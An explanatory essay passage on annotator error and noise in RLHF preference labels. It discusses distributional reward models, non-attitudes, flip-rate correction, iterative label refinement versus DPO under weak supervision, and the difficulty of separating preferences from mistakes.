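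The method doesn't identify the cause of the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational and careless choices as hidden context too, so a low r² could mean that people have different values, followed different instructions, or weren't paying attention.

### Can a noise model leave tastes alone?

A defender of loss correction can reply that the noise model can be limited to slips, such as clicking the wrong button or mixing up the two responses, while a separate model describes tastes. If 60% of people prefer A and slips flip 5% of labels, 59% of the recorded labels will favour A. Correcting for the 5% restores the 60–40 split, which preserves the minority preference.

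A distributional reward model could estimate the share who prefer A. *Diverging Preferences* trained one on every annotator's label, including ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences. The model predicted individual labels about as accurately as a standard model trained on combined labels (66.4% versus 66.3% on MultiPref). It was also better at identifying contested pairs, though still far from reliable. Given one contested pair and one on which annotators agreed, it identified the contested one 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, where chance is 50%.

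Neither this model nor the one from Siththaranjan and colleagues has a separate term for annotators' slips. Adding one would take a single parameter, the flip rate, but setting it is hard because ordinary labels generally can't identify it. The developer would need attention checks or repeated pairs to estimate it, and would have to avoid counting every disagreement as a slip.

### Answers with no preference behind them

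The reply assumes that a label expresses the annotator's taste unless it was a slip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML conference, disputes this. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion. The paper distinguishes these "non-attitudes" from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and confusion about the task.

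In one of its examples, an annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, an annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in wording. Among 44 cases where someone gave an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, the researchers classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as task confusion and 2% as genuine but unsettled views. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to labels in general.

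The paper considers the objection that richer noise models could handle these cases. It accepts that such models exist but argues that the categories need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, reword the question behind a constructed preference, and keep a genuine preference even if it is unpopular. The objection has some force for greetings, since a flip rate of one half removes that pair's influence, but less for the reactor ratings. If the wording of a request determines the answer, the developer has to decide which wording reveals what the person thinks, which a flip rate can't determine.

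The paper's best-known result, that removing inconsistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts, is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. So someone who carefully distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones within a theme would score as inconsistent. This might partly explain why the paper found inconsistent annotators to be more lenient.

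The calculation behind the 18.6% is also unclear. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the 18.6% is the sum of these changes, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Either way, the result shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right.

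### When most annotators pick the wrong answer

Now suppose a question has a correct answer, but a persuasive wrong one fools 70% of annotators. The labels favour the right answer 30% of the time. Correction at ε = 0.2 gives

(0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.167

so the estimate moves further from the truth, as in the earlier example with a flip rate of 0.6. Nothing in the labels points to the right rate for this pair, 0.7, and using it for the whole dataset would reverse the pairs that annotators judged well.

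If an answer fools 70% of annotators, keeping only unanimous labels makes things worse, because with three annotators 93% of those labels would be wrong. A majority vote would be wrong 78% of the time with three annotators and 98% of the time with 25. Methods that estimate reliability may also rate the 30% who were not fooled as less reliable.

The 70% figure is only an illustration, but the bias is familiar. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the problems with human feedback, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

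### Training with unreliable supervisors

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, ICLR 2025) tests what happens when supervisors find the task hard. The experiments needed tasks with known answers, to measure progress, and supervisors who often got them wrong. Most of the experiments used small language models instead of people as supervisors.

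The small model did two jobs. It wrote example answers, called demonstrations, after training on correct ones. A second copy learned to compare answers by choosing correct demonstrations over the output of half-trained versions of the first. A larger model then went through the usual two stages: supervised fine-tuning, which means learning to reproduce the demonstrations, and several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons. There were four settings:

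| Task | Supervisor | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 2 billion | 70 billion |
| Following instructions safely (SaferPaca) | 2 billion | 7 billion |

In every setting, the larger model after fine-tuning outperformed the supervisor whose answers it was trained on, but fell well short of the same model trained on correct answers. Adding DPO after fine-tuning helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse.

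Gao and colleagues found that DPO still helped when 45% of labels were wrong. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. In their simulations, the better response in every pair was still more likely to win, so the errors tended to cancel out. But a small model that gets a type of problem wrong will repeatedly favour the same wrong reasoning. Ye and colleagues expect traditional noise-handling methods to work poorly on these errors because they are systematic.

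They traced the failure to β, the constant that holds the model near its starting point. When they replaced the small model's comparisons with perfect ones on the mathematics task, DPO improved the model, and lower values of β worked better because they allowed larger changes. With the unreliable comparisons, a low β let the model learn the supervisor's mistakes. A high β prevented that but also kept the model too close to the flawed demonstrations it started from, so only a narrow range of values gave any improvement.

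### Iterative label refinement

Their alternative uses the same kind of comparison to repair the demonstrations. Each round of iterative label refinement (ILR) has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the other half, where it hasn't memorised any mistakes.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. At most 15% may change in a round.
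4. Train a fresh model on the updated demonstrations.

A wrong comparison does limited damage here, because it replaces one demonstration with a worse one and the next model is trained afresh. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct, the new answer is correct half the time, and comparisons are right 60% of the time. Out of 150 replacements, 90 would improve the data and 60 would make it worse, for a net gain of 30 correct demonstrations.

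ILR beat DPO in all four settings. The scales on Ye and colleagues' graphs suggest the gains were modest. They were at most about four percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and at most about nine in any setting. The comparisons were necessary, because replacing demonstrations without using the comparisons made the model worse.

The team also ran a study in which paid workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, in one to two minutes each, and made comparisons in 30 to 60 seconds each. One worker described a random forest, a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later chose a model's correct explanation to replace it. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, ILR improved results more than DPO did.

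DPO didn't fail in this study, though. With a low β it improved quickly and then levelled off, and with a high β it improved slowly. This resembled the simulations where demonstrations were unreliable but comparisons were accurate, so Ye and colleagues suspect that people could still compare these answers well under time pressure. The claim that DPO breaks down therefore rests on the small models. Hurrying people through easy tasks also differs from giving them tasks beyond their ability.

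ILR also relies on the supervisor being right more than half the time. If comparisons were right only 30% of the time, as with the persuasive answer above, 150 replacements would make 105 demonstrations worse and 45 better.

### Can preferences be separated from mistakes?

Each of these problems requires deciding which part of a person's behaviour is a mistake. Christiano, the first author of the 2017 Atari study, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even perfect data wouldn't settle this. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. Even then, he considers it a wide open problem to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants.

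Christiano's reason is that accuracy stops being a guide, because a more accurate model of a person also predicts that person's errors, and a perfect one would lead to an assistant that imitates them. To do better than people, the assistant needs a model of their mistakes that specifies which behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

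*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the problem by modelling a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

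The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Consider an annotator who keeps choosing fluent wrong answers:

- The annotator wants correct answers, and fluency is misleading them.
- The annotator wants fluent answers and chooses them perfectly.
- The annotator wants halting answers and always picks the opposite of what they want.

All three explanations predict the same labels. The one most people would give first is the most complicated, because it must describe both the annotator's goal and the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that explanations with no real account of mistakes will generally be among the simplest. They also argue that any sensible explanation has an about equally simple counterpart with the opposite reward, since reversing both what the annotator wants and how they act on it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Flip rates have the same ambiguity, because a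 high flip rate with the opposite true labels can predict the same data as a low one, so developers have to assume that most labels are correct.

These results are partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. They leave room for learning from preferences, but show that it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. One such assumption is that ε < ½. Another is that people fail through limited planning, which Tan, Mann and colleagues assume in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. This assumption lets their system infer a goal even from a failed attempt.

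Assumptions about what counts as a mistake needn't be arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Most people would agree that a misclick is a mistake, but there would be far more disagreement about whether someone who likes flattering answers is making one.

### What outside evidence can settle

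The strongest evidence of annotator error comes from answers a developer can check, such as arithmetic or code with tests. Checking a sample of these pairs shows how often annotators prefer a wrong answer, including when they all agree, which analysis of the labels alone can't reveal. The developer can then relabel the pairs annotators got wrong, or train directly on the results of the checks. But these checks can't decide between two correct answers that differ in length or tone, and an error rate measured on mathematics may not apply to medical or legal advice.

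Experts can extend the check to subjects where correctness takes judgement, but it matters which pairs they audit. Suppose persuasive wrong answers appear in 5% of pairs and fool 70% of annotators, while 5% of the other labels are wrong. The overall error rate is 8.3%, and a random audit of 400 pairs would include only about 20 with persuasive wrong answers. Correcting all labels using the 8.3% rate would lower the estimated preference for the right answer on those pairs from 30% to 26%. Concentrating the audit on confident, hard-to-check answers would make it more likely to find the problem.

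Experts can also all make the same mistake, and their knowledge doesn't give them the right to settle questions of taste. A doctor can say that an answer gives the wrong dose, but a frightened patient should have some say in whether the answer is blunt or gentle.

Showing annotators some items twice can expose random clicking and views that don't last. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. At a 5% repeat rate, this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition can't expose a stable error, because someone fooled by a persuasive answer may well be fooled by it again days later. The paper also warns that a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

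A more direct test is to show annotators what they missed and ask again. If someone switches after learning that the answer they chose gave the wrong dose, they have judged their own first label to be a mistake. If they still prefer the shorter answer after reading the case for the longer one, the developer has good reason to treat the label as a preference. This test assumes that informed second thoughts should count for more than first impressions, and a persuasive correction could mislead people as easily as a persuasive answer.
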